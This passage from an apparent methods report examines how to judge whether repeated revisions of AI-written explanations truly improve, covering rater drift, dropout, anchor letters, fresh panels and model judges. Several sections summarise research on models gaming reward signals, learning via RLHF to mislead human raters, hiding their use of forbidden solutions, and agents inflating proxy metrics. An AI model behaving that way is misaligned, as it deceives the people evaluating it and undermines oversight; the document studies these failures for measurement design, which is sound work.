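Most systems change between rounds, which makes a rise or fall in ratings much harder to interpret. In *Generating Automatic Feedback on UI Mockups with Large Language Models* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024), 12 designers used GPT-4 to improve app screens. A designer rated GPT-4's suggestions for a screen, edited the screen to follow the helpful ones, and then rated new suggestions for the edited version. Designers rated 52% of the first suggestions as accurate, but 39% of the later ones. The share they found helpful or very helpful fell from 47% to 33%.

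Duan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 performed worse once the screens had improved. This is plausible because a model that keeps reporting faults will raise more false alarms when few real faults remain. But the designers had changed too, since by the second round they had seen GPT-4's weaknesses, and five of them had dismissed a suggestion only to see it again justified by a different guideline. Agreement between designers was also very low, with coefficients of 0.16 for accuracy and 0.09 for helpfulness.

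In the same paper, three other designers rated GPT-4's suggestions for 51 screens without editing anything. They found 52% accurate and 49% helpful, almost the same as the first-round figures. If these designers had also rated the later suggestions without knowing which round they came from, their scores could have shown whether the suggestions themselves had become worse.

The standard of success may have drifted in the study *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025). Twenty people, most of them graduate students, wrote instructions telling a language model how to sort tweets into five classes, from extremely negative to extremely positive. They looked at the results, revised the instructions at least four times, and finally labelled 50 tweets by hand. The researchers then checked how often the model's labels matched the person's own under each version of the instructions.

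Only nine of the 20 participants had better instructions after four revisions than at the start, yet participants rated the tool an average of 6.4 out of 7 for helping them improve their instructions. Two of the eight people who saw the model's explanations for its labels had improved by the end, compared with seven of the 12 who did not see them. Those 12 include two people whom the researchers had assigned to see explanations but who turned them off, so the groups were no longer fully random.

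The group with explanations also started out ahead, with 59% accuracy compared with 51%, and finished slightly ahead, with 56% compared with 54%. He and colleagues say that this early lead arose before anyone had seen an explanation. People did write their first instructions before then, but they wrote the labels used to score those instructions at the end of the session. If reading the explanations had brought people's opinions closer to the model's, their first instructions would score higher against these later labels. There is some evidence that this happened. People who had seen explanations agreed with each other more in their final labels (an average coefficient of 0.33, compared with 0.19), and He and colleagues suggest that the explanations had encouraged them to align with the model. The early lead could also be due to chance, because the groups were small (eight people in one and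 12 in the other).

The bank would have the same problem if it asked raters after the last round whether the letters had improved, because they would judge the first letter by standards they had partly learned from the later ones.

### Tiredness, departures and adopted comments

Evidence on fatigue is thin. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, asked 15 published researchers to refine a language model's summaries of papers they knew well, either by sending the model comments or by editing its text directly and letting it continue from there. Participants found sending comments more tiring. One said that fatigue became severe when the model repeated a mistake after being corrected, and others complained that it changed parts they had already approved, so they had to reread everything.

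Choi and colleagues compared fatigue between ways of giving feedback. They did not compare fatigue in early and late rounds or test whether tired people score differently. A tired rater might become irritable and mark everything down, or give every letter a 3 to finish sooner. Giving every letter a 3 could be hard to notice because it would barely change the mean score of a letter that was already close to 3.

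Raters who see no result from their comments may leave. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), an overview of the field, advises developers to always honour feedback, since users may otherwise stop interacting with the system. This is a design principle, and the overview gives no dropout rate. If the principle is right, people whose suggestions the bank rejected will leave first, and they may well be the ones who still dislike the letter.

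Raters who stay may like the new version partly because it reflects their own comments. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a 2015 study of software that recommends academic papers, in which people who could adjust the settings found the same recommendations more relevant than people who couldn't. Adjusting settings is different from having a suggestion adopted, though, so the study is only indirect evidence.

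*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a somewhat closer test. Thirty people judged a language model's plans for a robot that had to carry balls between rooms. In one condition, they could choose the step from which the model should rewrite its plan. Their trust averaged 4.45 out of 7 in that condition, compared with 3.85 in the condition without revision. They also judged slightly fewer plans correctly, an average of 1.38 out of 2 compared with 1.52. Neither difference was significant.

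Chen, Yang and colleagues think that revision may create trust without improving anything. A simpler possibility is that trust was higher in the revision condition because people there had not just been told that the model had failed. Without revision, people learned whether each plan was right, and half of the plans were wrong, whereas people in the revision condition saw a new plan but no verdict.

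Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni call the evidence on feedback and trust inconclusive. They contrast the 2020 face-box experiment with one from the same year by Smith-Renner and colleagues. In the Smith-Renner experiment, explanations of a poor model lowered people's trust, and the chance to give feedback restored some of it. Some participants expected the model to improve after the session whether or not they had given feedback. A panel may therefore expect the second letter to be better even if the bank says nothing about it.

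This creates a conflict between keeping raters and measuring their opinions. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend showing people what has improved after an update, which is sensible if the aim is to keep them involved. But showing a panel the improvements reveals which version is new and leads raters to expect something better. The bank could wait until everyone has scored the new letter before reporting what it changed. It could also have one group write comments and a different group give scores, so that no one rates a letter containing their own suggestion.

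### Four parts of an observed change

The earlier formula for rater severity can be extended to cover rounds. The score that rater *j* gives letter *i* in round *t* is

score = μ + qᵢ − sⱼ + dₜ + eᵢⱼₜ

where dₜ is the drift that the raters share in that round, and the other terms are the overall mean, the quality of the letter, the rater's severity and random error. If the bank subtracts the first round's mean from the second's, μ drops out, and four differences remain:

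observed change = change in the explanation + drift + change in who remains + chance

The bank's 0.7 could come entirely from improvement in the letter (0.7 + 0 + 0 + 0), or equally from the other three terms with no improvement in the letter (0 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1).

The third part, the change in who remains, can be large. Suppose ten people gave the first letter scores of 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 4, an average of 3.1, and the three who gave it 2 do not come back. The other seven gave it an average of 3.57. If they give the new letter an average of 3.86, the published averages would show a gain of 0.76, but the people who read both letters raised their scores by an average of only 0.29.

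Comparing only people who answered in both rounds corrects for the loss of the three raters who found the first letter least clear, but it also limits the result to people who were willing to return. The revision may have been meant for readers like the three who left, so the bank should ask them for one more rating, even if they do not want to stay on the panel.

### Subtracting the drift

An anchor explanation is one that the bank leaves unchanged and asks people to rate again in every round. Because the text stays the same, a consistent rise or fall in the same people's scores must come from a change in the raters.

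Suppose the bank starts again with a panel of 40 and no one drops out. In each round, everyone rates the letter under revision and an anchor letter about a refused increase in a credit card limit:

| Letter | Round 1 | Round 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised between rounds | 3.0 | 3.8 | +0.8 |
| Anchor, unchanged | 3.4 | 3.7 | +0.3 |
| Difference in change | | | +0.5 |

The anchor letter's rating rose by 0.3 without any editing. If drift raised the other letter's rating by the same amount, the remaining 0.5 of its gain can be attributed to the revision.

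That 0.5 is still subject to chance. If one person's change in score for one letter has a standard deviation of 0.85, and random errors for the two letters are unrelated, the difference between the two changes has a standard deviation of 0.85 × √2, or about 1.2. With 40 people, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, so the revision probably helped. With ten people, it would run from about −0.4 to 1.4, and the bank would have learned very little. Subtracting the anchor's change makes the estimate fairer but less precise, because the anchor's scores also contain errors. Averaging the changes of several anchors recovers some of the lost precision.

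### When drift differs between explanations

The subtraction works only if drift is the same for both letters. Drift may differ between tasks, since estimates fell in one task and rose in another in the experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues. The two tasks had different participants, so this does not prove that one person would drift in both directions. Still, an anchor should at least be the same kind of document as the letter it is meant to correct.

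Ratings can drift by different amounts even when both letters are loan refusals. If the bank used its old letter as the anchor, raters who had since learned what a debt-to-income ratio is would find that letter clearer the second time. That knowledge would help them less with the new letter, which no longer uses the phrase. Subtracting the old letter's gain would therefore overcorrect for drift and make the revision look worse than it was. An anchor about credit card limits could make the revision look better than it was if the two letters share too little. Raters who have become familiar with the reasons for loan refusals may find any new letter about them easier to follow, and ratings of the credit card letter would not reflect that change.

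Raters' pride in having a comment adopted affects only their ratings of the letter that contains it. The anchor contains no rater's suggestions, so the whole effect stays in the 0.5 and looks like better writing. The same happens if raters can tell which letter the bank has been revising.

Raters may also recognise the anchor and repeat their old score to be consistent. Its score would then stay the same even if their standards had changed. Longer gaps between rounds make this less likely. The bank could also use several letters of equal difficulty as anchors and vary which one each person reads first, as Honeycutt and colleagues varied the order of their passages. An anchor that starts at 4.8 out of 5 has almost no room to rise, so anchors need to start at about the same level as the letter under revision, or cover a range of levels.

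### Asking people who have seen neither version

A fresh panel avoids many of these problems. The bank recruits people who have never read either letter, gives each of them one version at random, and does not tell them which is newer. Their judgments have not drifted over earlier rounds, and neither letter was revised in response to their comments. Like a real applicant, each of them reads one letter and has never discussed its wording.

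If the fresh panel rates the revised letter about 0.5 higher, the anchor calculation was probably sound. If it finds no difference, the revision may have helped only people who already knew the first letter, or pleased those who had asked for the changes.

A smaller gap between the two results could easily be noise. Suppose 100 new people read each version, their scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the revised letter scores 0.2 higher on average. The interval around that difference runs from about −0.1 to 0.5. The returning panel's estimate was 0.5, which is 0.3 higher than the new panel's, but the interval around that 0.3 runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so the bank could not conclude that the two panels disagreed.

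New raters can also help explain why the anchor letter's score rose from 3.4 to 3.7. If some of them rate the letter in the second round and give it 3.4, as the original panel first did, taking part in the rounds probably raised the returning members' scores. If the new raters also give it 3.7, the cause is more likely something outside the panel, such as a news story about lending that taught everyone the vocabulary.

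A rater is fresh only once, so the bank needs new raters for each comparison. Hiring new crowd workers is affordable, but finding new experts is difficult if only a dozen people know the subject. In that case, the bank may have to rely on anchors in most rounds and save a few experts for a final comparison.

### Experts and lay people in the same loop

None of the studies in this section follows expert and lay raters through the same rounds of explanation, feedback and revision. The closest are two text experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues, the first with crowd workers and the second with computer science students. Perceived accuracy rose in both groups, so some technical education did not prevent drift. But the passage order differed between the experiments, and nothing was revised in response to either group.

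Lay and expert raters will probably change in different ways. Lay raters have more vocabulary to learn, so their ratings of understandability can rise more while the text stays the same. Data scientists already know the terms but may learn how the model behaves, and become either more tolerant of its quirks or better at spotting its mistakes. Each group therefore needs its own measure of drift. If the anchor's rating rises by 0.4 among applicants and 0.1 among data scientists, subtracting the average of 0.25 from both would correct the applicants' ratings too little and the data scientists' too much.

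If more lay raters than experts dropped out, the mix of raters would change, and the average score of an unchanged letter could shift. The same could happen if the bank recruited a larger share of experts for the second round.

Lay raters also learn more about the subject with every round. After reading and discussing ten refusal letters, they know more about credit scoring than most loan applicants, so their clarity ratings are no longer a good guide to what a first-time reader will understand. The bank could replace its lay raters every round and keep its experts, whose familiarity with the model may help them find errors. Only the experts would then have taken part in earlier rounds, and the bank would have to allow for that when comparing how the two groups' scores had changed.

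## How repeated rounds change the explanations

Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, tested what happens when a language model keeps revising its own explanation. Raters scored every version after the revising was over, and each rater saw the versions in a different random order. Drift in their scoring therefore couldn't favour the later versions, so any consistent difference in the scores must come from the texts. Experts' ratings rose for three rounds but later fell, and the last version scored below the first draft.

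### Eleven versions of advice to rice farmers

The model being explained predicted rice yields on a farm in Fukushima, Japan, from soil measurements, weather and farming practices, using data from 28 fields over three years. A SHAP plot showed how the 20 most influential factors raised or lowered its predictions. In Round 0, the explaining model, Claude Sonnet 4, received this plot and a list of the variables, and wrote recommendations for farmers. In each of ten further rounds, it looked for gaps in its advice, wrote code to produce more figures from the farm's data, and rewrote the advice using the results. It had access to the whole earlier conversation. By Round 10, the analysis included 93 figures.

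Twelve subject-matter experts, all crop scientists with doctorates, scored all eleven versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria: clarity, conciseness, specificity, practicality, relevance to the farm, attention to costs, and scientific credibility. Nobody told them which round a version came from. Their average score rose from 3.68 in Round 0 to 4.91 in Round 3, then fell to 2.64 in Round 10.

Specificity improved most, by 2.17 points at its peak. The round 0 explanation recommended shallow flooding in hot periods without giving a depth. The round 3 explanation recommended keeping the water 3 to 5 cm deep in cool periods, and protecting the plants if maximum temperatures stayed below 22 °C for more than five days in a row. These instructions are easier to follow, but they can't have come from the farm's data, which had no measurements of water depth and gave the weather only as averages over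 four growth stages. Claude Sonnet 4 probably drew on general knowledge about rice. The advice may be sound, but it doesn't explain the yield model, and none of the seven criteria covered whether the text matched the SHAP plot.

Yamaguchi and colleagues raise a similar objection to the advice on costs. The data contained no prices or expenses, yet scores for cost consideration rose to 4.67 in Rounds 7 and 8 and were still 4.50 in Round 10. Raters scored only whether the advice addressed economic factors, so advice with invented economic claims could score well. The other six criteria averaged only about 2.3 by Round 10. Conciseness fell from a peak of 4.83 to 2.33.

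The researchers compare this pattern to the bias–variance trade-off in statistics, where a model that is too simple misses real patterns and one that is too complex fits accidents in the data. They liken the early advice to the simple model and the late advice to the complex one. But variance is how much a result would change with different data, which they could not measure from a single chain of revisions. A more direct explanation is that in every round they requested more figures, and then advice that combined the new information with the old. If they had requested shorter advice in each round, it might have peaked later or not declined at all.

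No farmers took part, so the crop scientists had to guess what a busy farmer could use. They also knew the texts came from eleven cycles of revision and could have guessed that the longest came last. Scientists who expected revision to help might have rated long texts higher, while those who distrusted endless revision might have rated them lower.

### Fourteen model judges

Yamaguchi and colleagues also had 14 language models score the same versions on the same criteria.

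| Score | Crop scientists: highest | Crop scientists: Round 10 | Model judges: highest | Model judges: Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven criteria | 4.91 (Round 3) | 2.64 | 6.21 (Round 4) | 5.18 |
| Conciseness | 4.83 (Rounds 1 and 3) | 2.33 | 5.93 (Round 0) | 5.14 |
| Cost consideration | 4.67 (Rounds 7 and 8) | 4.50 | 6.93 (Round 9) | 6.71 |

The model judges' scores were too high by 1.4 to 2.3 points, depending on the criterion. They ranked the versions similarly to the crop scientists, with rank correlations from 0.58 for clarity to 0.90 for scientific credibility. These correlations are imprecise because there were only eleven versions to rank. The 95% interval for clarity runs from −0.28 to 0.79.

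The two panels also disagreed about whether ten rounds of revision had helped. The model judges rated Round 10 higher than Round 0, which averaged 4.78, while the crop scientists rated Round 10 a full point lower than Round 0. A developer who relied on model judges and compared only the first and last versions would have published advice that the experts thought worse than the original.

The model judges varied widely in how closely they matched the crop scientists. Gemini 3.0 Pro's highest-scoring round was within one round of the scientists' on seven of eight measures (the seven criteria and their average). Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, came that close on only one, the worst result of the 14 judges. Random choice would do so on two or three. Yamaguchi and colleagues connect this result to self-preference, the tendency of language models to favour their own writing. But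 Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all eleven versions, so a general liking for its own style would have raised every score without changing which round scored highest. It would have to prefer its later versions, perhaps because it values the kind of material it tends to add. The result could also be chance, since only one of the judges had written the advice.

### Why the best of eleven scores is too high

Suppose that all eleven versions were equally good. Their average scores would still differ, because each average contains some error, and the version with the luckiest error would come out on top. If one rater's score for a version typically varies by about one point for reasons unrelated to its quality, an average over 12 raters has a standard error of 1/√12, or 0.29. The highest of eleven such averages is then expected to be 1.59 standard errors above the true value:

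1.59 × 0.29 = 0.46

(The multiplier assumes that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution.) The more versions a developer tries, the larger the expected exaggeration:

| Equally good versions | Expected exaggeration of the top score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.34 |
| 11 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.65 |

Luck of this size can't explain the whole pattern in the rice study. If the versions had been equally good, the highest and lowest averages would typically have differed by about 0.9 points, but they differed by at least 2.27. The average rose by 1.23 points from Round 0 to Round 3, although the Round 3 figure of 4.91 is probably too high. Yamaguchi and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through all eleven averages, and it peaks at 4.52, between Rounds 2 and 3. Luck may explain part of the difference between 4.91 and 4.52, but a smooth curve also tends to flatten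 a real peak.

A one-way analysis of variance found clear differences between rounds (p < 0.001). It treated the scores as independent, although the same 12 people had scored every version. This error often makes the test less likely to detect real differences, because it counts variation in how harshly people rate as noise, so the versions probably did differ. It is less certain that the third round is usually the best, because all eleven versions come from one chain of revisions by one model. A second run on the same data might have peaked in Round 1 or Round 6. More runs, rather than more raters, would settle this.

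A developer can avoid the exaggeration by having one group of raters choose a version and another estimate its quality. With 12 raters, six could pick the winner and the other six could supply its published score. The second group's average would be less precise than an average of all 12, with a standard error of 0.41 instead of 0.29, but the luck that helped the version win would no longer inflate it.

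### When scores steer the revisions

Claude Sonnet 4 never saw the ratings, so optimizing for them can't have caused the decline in the rice advice. But if ratings determine which explanation is kept, a more appealing explanation can be chosen over a more helpful one.

Suppose the bank's language model writes ten refusal letters, and each letter's average rating is the sum of three independent parts: how much it helps applicants, how appealing it sounds, and error. Across the ten letters, helpfulness has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, appeal 0.6 and error 0.29. The ratings then have a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.6² + 0.29²) = 0.73. The top letter should score about 1.54 × 0.73 = 1.12 points above the average letter, and each part contributes in proportion to its variance:

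| Part of the rating | Expected share of the winner's lead |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.19 |
| Appeal | 0.76 |
| Error | 0.18 |

If new raters scored the winning letter, the 0.18 from error would disappear, but the 0.76 from appeal would remain, because the new raters would like the same things. The letter is slightly more helpful than average, but by much less than its score suggests. If appealing letters also tended to be less accurate, choosing by ratings could make the letters worse.

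Bao, Leinonen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Iterative Enhancement for Improving Learnersourced Multiple-Choice Question Explanations*, built a loop of this kind called ILearner-LLM. It uses data from PeerWise, a platform where students write multiple-choice questions with explanations and rate each other's questions from 0 to 5. The researchers trained one language model to predict these ratings. Another model wrote an explanation, received the predicted rating and a request for a better explanation, and tried again, producing six versions in all. The predicted ratings rose by only 0.01 to 0.12 points.

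The students had rated whole questions, including the wording and the wrong answer options, so most of what the prediction model learned was about things a new explanation could not change. Its typical error for one question was 0.3 to 0.5 points, several times larger than the gains. Bao and colleagues also kept whichever version scored best on a combination of predicted rating and similarity to the student's own explanation. Taking the best of six would raise that score even if the feedback had no effect, and they did not compare it with the best of six separate first drafts. When GPT-4 wrote the explanations and saw only its latest rating, revision usually failed to improve that score. Its first attempt was the best for 58% to 74% of questions, depending on the subject, compared with the roughly 17% expected if later versions were just as good and ties were rare. The study reports no human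 ratings of the revised explanations.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports human ratings, but of college application essays rather than explanations. The same language model acted as author and judge, in separate roles, and revised each essay five times. People with a humanities background scored the versions on the same ten-point scale as the judge, and nobody saw two versions from the same chain of revisions. When GPT-3.5 played both roles, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which levelled off and then fell at the end. By the human ratings, the essays kept improving only in grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge still scored the essays too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

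A fresh copy of the GPT-3.5 judge, shown one essay at a time without the earlier exchanges, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between human and judge scores was also no longer significant when the author and judge saw different amounts of the history. Pan and colleagues suggest that the shared history leads both roles to misread the scoring guide in the same way. A bank that uses a model judge could therefore start a new conversation for every letter, although this wouldn't remove a bias toward polished writing that the judge had from the start.

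Training can also teach a model to mislead human judges, even when nobody designed it to. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to produce answers people approve of. After the training, people approved a larger share of the model's answers, although hardly more of them were correct. They also accepted wrong answers more often, because the model had learned to argue for them more convincingly.

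### What a rater of the text cannot reward

Raters can't reward an explanation for honesty about something they can't see. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave a language model maths problems and a "math book" containing the solutions, which they told it not to use. They then used a reward model, which predicts how good people would consider a response, to pick the best of 16 responses to each problem. With this selection, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of explanations that disclosed use of the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

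Most of the gain in accuracy did not depend on cheating. When the researchers replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, picking the best of 16 still raised accuracy from about 56% to 79%. Having the right solution raised accuracy by 19 percentage points without selection and 15 with it, so selection did not make the model depend more on the solution, but it did favour explanations that hid the model's use of it.

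Their second task gives stronger evidence that selection can make behaviour worse. The model had to fill in a pronoun in a sentence about a toolmaker or another worker without relying on stereotypes about who does the job. Picking the best of 16 raised the share of stereotypical answers from 56.7% to 72.4%. The effect of naming the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points, while the share of explanations that acknowledged the profession rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

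A human rater who saw only the response would have the same difficulty as the reward model. Ferreira and colleagues address this problem by answering each question again without the forbidden information and telling the reward model whether the answer changed. In their controlled tests, this reduced the number of misleading explanations. Giving the bank's raters the SHAP list would serve the same purpose.

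Revising to improve a score can go wrong even when the score isn't based on a person's or model's opinion. An early version of *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined software agents that repeatedly rewrote programs to improve an easily computed measure of performance. In 73.8% of attempts on one set of tasks and 46.8% on another, the measure improved but performance on the real task did not.

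The choice of criteria also matters. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), explanations that model judges had rated highly gave human learners no advantage over studying without explanations. In an exploratory subgroup analysis, short explanations by experts helped the learners who had started out strongest. The model judges' criteria did not penalise needless complexity. In the rice study, the crop scientists rated conciseness separately, so their scores reflected the explanations' growing length, which a panel asked only about costs would have missed.

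### Revising against the explained model

Developers can also revise explanations against tests of the explained model, which don't depend on what readers like. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, asked four small language models to answer questions, explain their answers and revise the explanations three times. To test faithfulness, the researchers inserted a word into a question, such as an adjective before a noun. If the answer changed, the new word must have influenced it, and an explanation that didn't mention the word counted as unfaithful. They compared several kinds of feedback, including these two:

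| Feedback to the model | Unfaithful at first | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five words that most influenced the answer | 54.8% | 38.5% | 36.6% | 36.0% |
| Its own written criticism | 54.8% | 50.6% | 48.6% | 47.6% |

The first row shows the most successful method, which measured each word's influence by how much attention the model gave it. Nearly nine-tenths of its improvement came in the first round. On average, neither kind of feedback made explanations worse in later rounds, but the experiment stopped after three. The rice advice scored highest in Round 3 and declined only afterward, so three rounds would not have revealed its decline either.

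The explanations also grew longer, and a longer text is more likely to contain any particular word. Length can't fully explain the improvement, because the models' own criticism produced the longest explanations but the smallest gain. A more serious problem is that the successful feedback closely resembles the test, since the feedback lists influential words and the test checks whether one appears. An explanation can mention a word and still misdescribe its effect. The bank's letter with the false sentence about the credit cards would pass because it mentions the cards.

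Tests that change the input can examine more than what an explanation mentions. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains one model to explain how another scores responses, using the scoring model's feedback on altered inputs. This training made the explanations more faithful and better at predicting which response the scoring model would prefer.

Counterfactual explanations can be tested exactly. If a letter states that 5,000 more income would have led to acceptance, the bank can check this by entering an income of 33,000 into its credit scorer. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, used this kind of test on texts. A language model edited a news article or film review to make a classifier change its decision. If the edit failed, the language model received feedback and tried again, stopping at the first success.

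Some of the improvement came from trying again rather than from the feedback. In one comparison on news articles, 74.2% of the edits succeeded without feedback and 73.5% with written feedback. On another task, though, written feedback raised the success rate from 50.8% to 63.8%. Keeping the successful attempt is also a form of selection, but it doesn't exaggerate the result, because the classifier has either changed its decision or it hasn't. Extra attempts therefore produce more real successes, but when the attempts are judged by noisy ratings, some of the high scores will be due to chance.

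A counterfactual can pass the test without being useful. For example, the credit scorer might accept the applicant if she had an income she has no chance of earning. Wang and colleagues therefore asked three people to rate ten examples. Their method averaged 5.13 out of 6 for overall satisfaction, compared with 2.93 and 2.67 for two other methods. The difference is large, but three people are too few to show how most readers would respond.

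### When the explaining model does not use the feedback

If a panel's ratings stay the same after a revision, its comments may have been unhelpful, or the language model may not have acted on them. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models use good feedback. The models had up to ten attempts at problems with known answers. After each mistake, a second model with access to the right answer explained what had gone wrong without revealing it. Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four attempts, then levelled off below what the models could have reached by using all the feedback. On one set of competition maths problems, even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below that level. Most of the remaining errors occurred because the model failed to apply clear and accurate feedback.

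These models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may do better. Jiang and colleagues chose problems with definite answers, so the models may respond differently to a comment that a letter sounds cold. The models retried only the problems they had got wrong, so accuracy could not fall. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote all the rice advice in every round and could lose good parts. The bank could reduce that risk by asking for changes only to the sentences that raters criticised. Before sending a new letter to the panel, it should check that each comment it accepted has changed the text.

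### When to stop

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that systems like theirs need to stop early. Stopping early saves computing time and spares raters from reading poor versions, but it isn't needed to protect farmers from the decline after Round 3. A developer who saves every version can run all ten rounds and still give farmers the third.

Stopping as soon as the average rating falls is risky, because the average can fall by chance. Suppose each revision really improves the letter by 0.2 points and each average has a standard error of 0.29. The difference between two averages then has a standard error of 0.29 × √2, or 0.41, and the better letter will score lower about 31% of the time. Waiting for two rounds without a new high score makes a mistaken stop less likely but adds an extra round.

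Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest using model judges to reduce the work for experts. Experts would first score a small set of versions. The developer would then keep only the model judges whose highest-rated round was within one round of the experts', and would exclude any related to the model that produces the explanations. In later runs, revision would stop when the highest score from these judges stopped improving, and experts would check only the chosen version.

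This would save expert time if judges that did well on the first set also did well on the next, but the researchers have not tested it and describe it as guidance from a single case. The judge that did best out of 14 on eleven versions was probably partly lucky, as was the version that 12 people rated highest out of eleven. The developer should test the chosen judges on a second expert-scored chain before relying on them. The experts' final check also needs to include the first draft, because experts who see only the chosen version could approve something worse than the original.

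An exact test gives a simpler stopping rule, as in the counterfactual study. When Wang and colleagues let revisions continue after a success, some later edits undid it. The bank could stop revising the factual part of a letter once every statement matches the SHAP list. It could also require a source for every number. In the rice study, that rule would have flagged the water depth in Round 3 and the cost figures in later rounds.

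The factual check can't measure clarity or usefulness, so the bank still needs ratings to choose between the letters that pass. It has to decide beforehand how much each quality counts. In the rice study, the crop scientists favoured Round 1 or 3 for conciseness and Round 7 or 8 for cost consideration, so a developer who picked the criterion afterwards could have justified choosing any of these rounds. A fresh panel can then compare the winning letter with the original, which the bank should keep unless the panel finds the new one better.

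## What happens when a model does the rating

Finding a fresh panel for every version soon becomes expensive. If the bank's language model writes ten versions of each of 50 letters, and each version needs three ratings, one round takes 1,500 readings. A model judge can do this much faster. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) paid about $0.30 to have a model judge re-grade 1,000 steps of mathematical reasoning. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues had two people evaluate 920 explanations and used GPT-4o to evaluate another 4,140.

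### Setting up a judge

A judge's prompt contains the criteria, the scale, the explanation and any material a rater would need to check it. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, used a judge to score feedback on students' answers in a programming course. Their prompt described what earns 0, 1 or 2 points on each of five criteria, and included the code, some correct answers, the student's answer and the feedback. The judge had to return five numbers. Lukassen and colleagues had their judges work through a series of steps and return an answer, a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and a one-sentence reason. The reason can reveal that a judge misread the text, but it is itself a machine explanation and may not describe how the judge reached its score.

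Developers also choose a temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. At 0, a judge gives nearly the same answer every time, so repeating the run adds little. At 1, its answers vary, and averaging several runs evens out the variation. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reports that samples of 100 runs reproduced 93.4% of the comparisons that each model made with all its data, and samples of 300 reproduced 96.7%. These figures measure a model's agreement with itself. More runs give a more precise estimate of the model's ratings, but those ratings may still differ from people's.

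If a judge compares two letters instead of scoring them separately, the bank should run each comparison in both orders. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which reordering the answers changed which one won.

### Models in place of participants

A model can also do the task that a human participant would do in an experiment. Kenny and colleagues tested this by adapting five studies with human participants for 14 models. They compared how people and models ranked the kinds of explanation, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

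| Task | Order for people, best first | Models with the same order | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a hidden rule | Counterfactuals, stated causes, examples only | 8 of 14 | 0.71 |
| Guessing incomes with an AI's advice | Similar cases, no advice, feature contributions | 4 of 14 | 0.67 |
| Improving a diabetes model | Data and model explanations, data only, model only | 6 of 14 | 0.57 |
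| Rating interest in a recommended film | Six conditions, with similar viewers' ratings near the top | 0 of 14 | 0.76 |

Three conditions can be ranked in only six orders. One matches the human order, and two others differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, which gives a correlation of 0.5. A model that ranked at random would therefore have a positive correlation half the time, and two or three of 14 such models would match the human order exactly. Eight models matched it on the hidden rule, well above chance, but the four that matched it on incomes are too few to be well above chance. However, all 14 models had positive correlations on incomes, which would be very unlikely if they had ranked independently at random.

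The fifth study concerned loan refusals. People had been less willing to follow advice that required larger changes, and all 14 models showed the same pattern, with an average correlation of 0.51. This figure relates the models' willingness to the size of the change, not to people's ratings.

The models most clearly failed to match people on the diabetes task, in which 70 healthcare professionals had chosen data for training a classifier. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human order on the hidden-rule and income tasks but scored −0.5 on this one. A model that imitates participants well in one study may therefore fail to do so in another. Kenny and colleagues also left a second advice task out of their main results, because the models classified short biographies so accurately without help that explanations could make little difference.

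They give a simple condition under which a model's errors leave the order unchanged. Let μᵢ and μⱼ be people's average scores for two explanations, and εᵢ and εⱼ the amounts by which the model's scores differ from them. The order is safe if

|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

Suppose people rate the bank's two letters 3.1 and 3.8, and a model rates them 4.3 and 4.6. The model overrates the first letter by 1.2 and the second by 0.8. It still ranks the better letter higher because the difference between its errors, 0.4, is smaller than the 0.7 gap between the human ratings. If people had rated the letters 3.1 and 3.3, the same errors would have produced 4.3 and 4.1, and the model would have ranked the worse letter higher.

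Across 26 comparisons, more models reproduced the human order when the difference between people's average ratings was larger (a rank correlation of 0.54). A simulated panel is therefore more likely to agree with people when it compares a real explanation with an empty one than when it compares two drafts that differ by a sentence. Developers have to choose between such similar drafts in most rounds of revision.

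### Did the models remember the published results?

A model that had read a study during training could repeat its findings without simulating anyone. To check for this, Kenny and colleagues asked GPT-4o, 30 times per explanation, what average rating the explanation had received in the 2000 film study. The averages of its answers correlated with the published ones at only 0.21, and the researchers conclude that memory was unlikely to have affected the results.

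This is reassuring about GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had the second-lowest correlation of the 14 models on the film task. Kenny and colleagues did not run the memory test on GPT-5 mini and o4-mini, which matched people best. They acknowledge that a model's failure to reproduce a result under one prompt doesn't prove the result was absent from training. A model might also have learned that similar viewers' ratings had worked well without memorizing any numbers. For the hidden-rule task, they took the stronger precaution of inventing new data, because the original study had used a widely published formula for blood alcohol.

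### What the models did with earlier feedback

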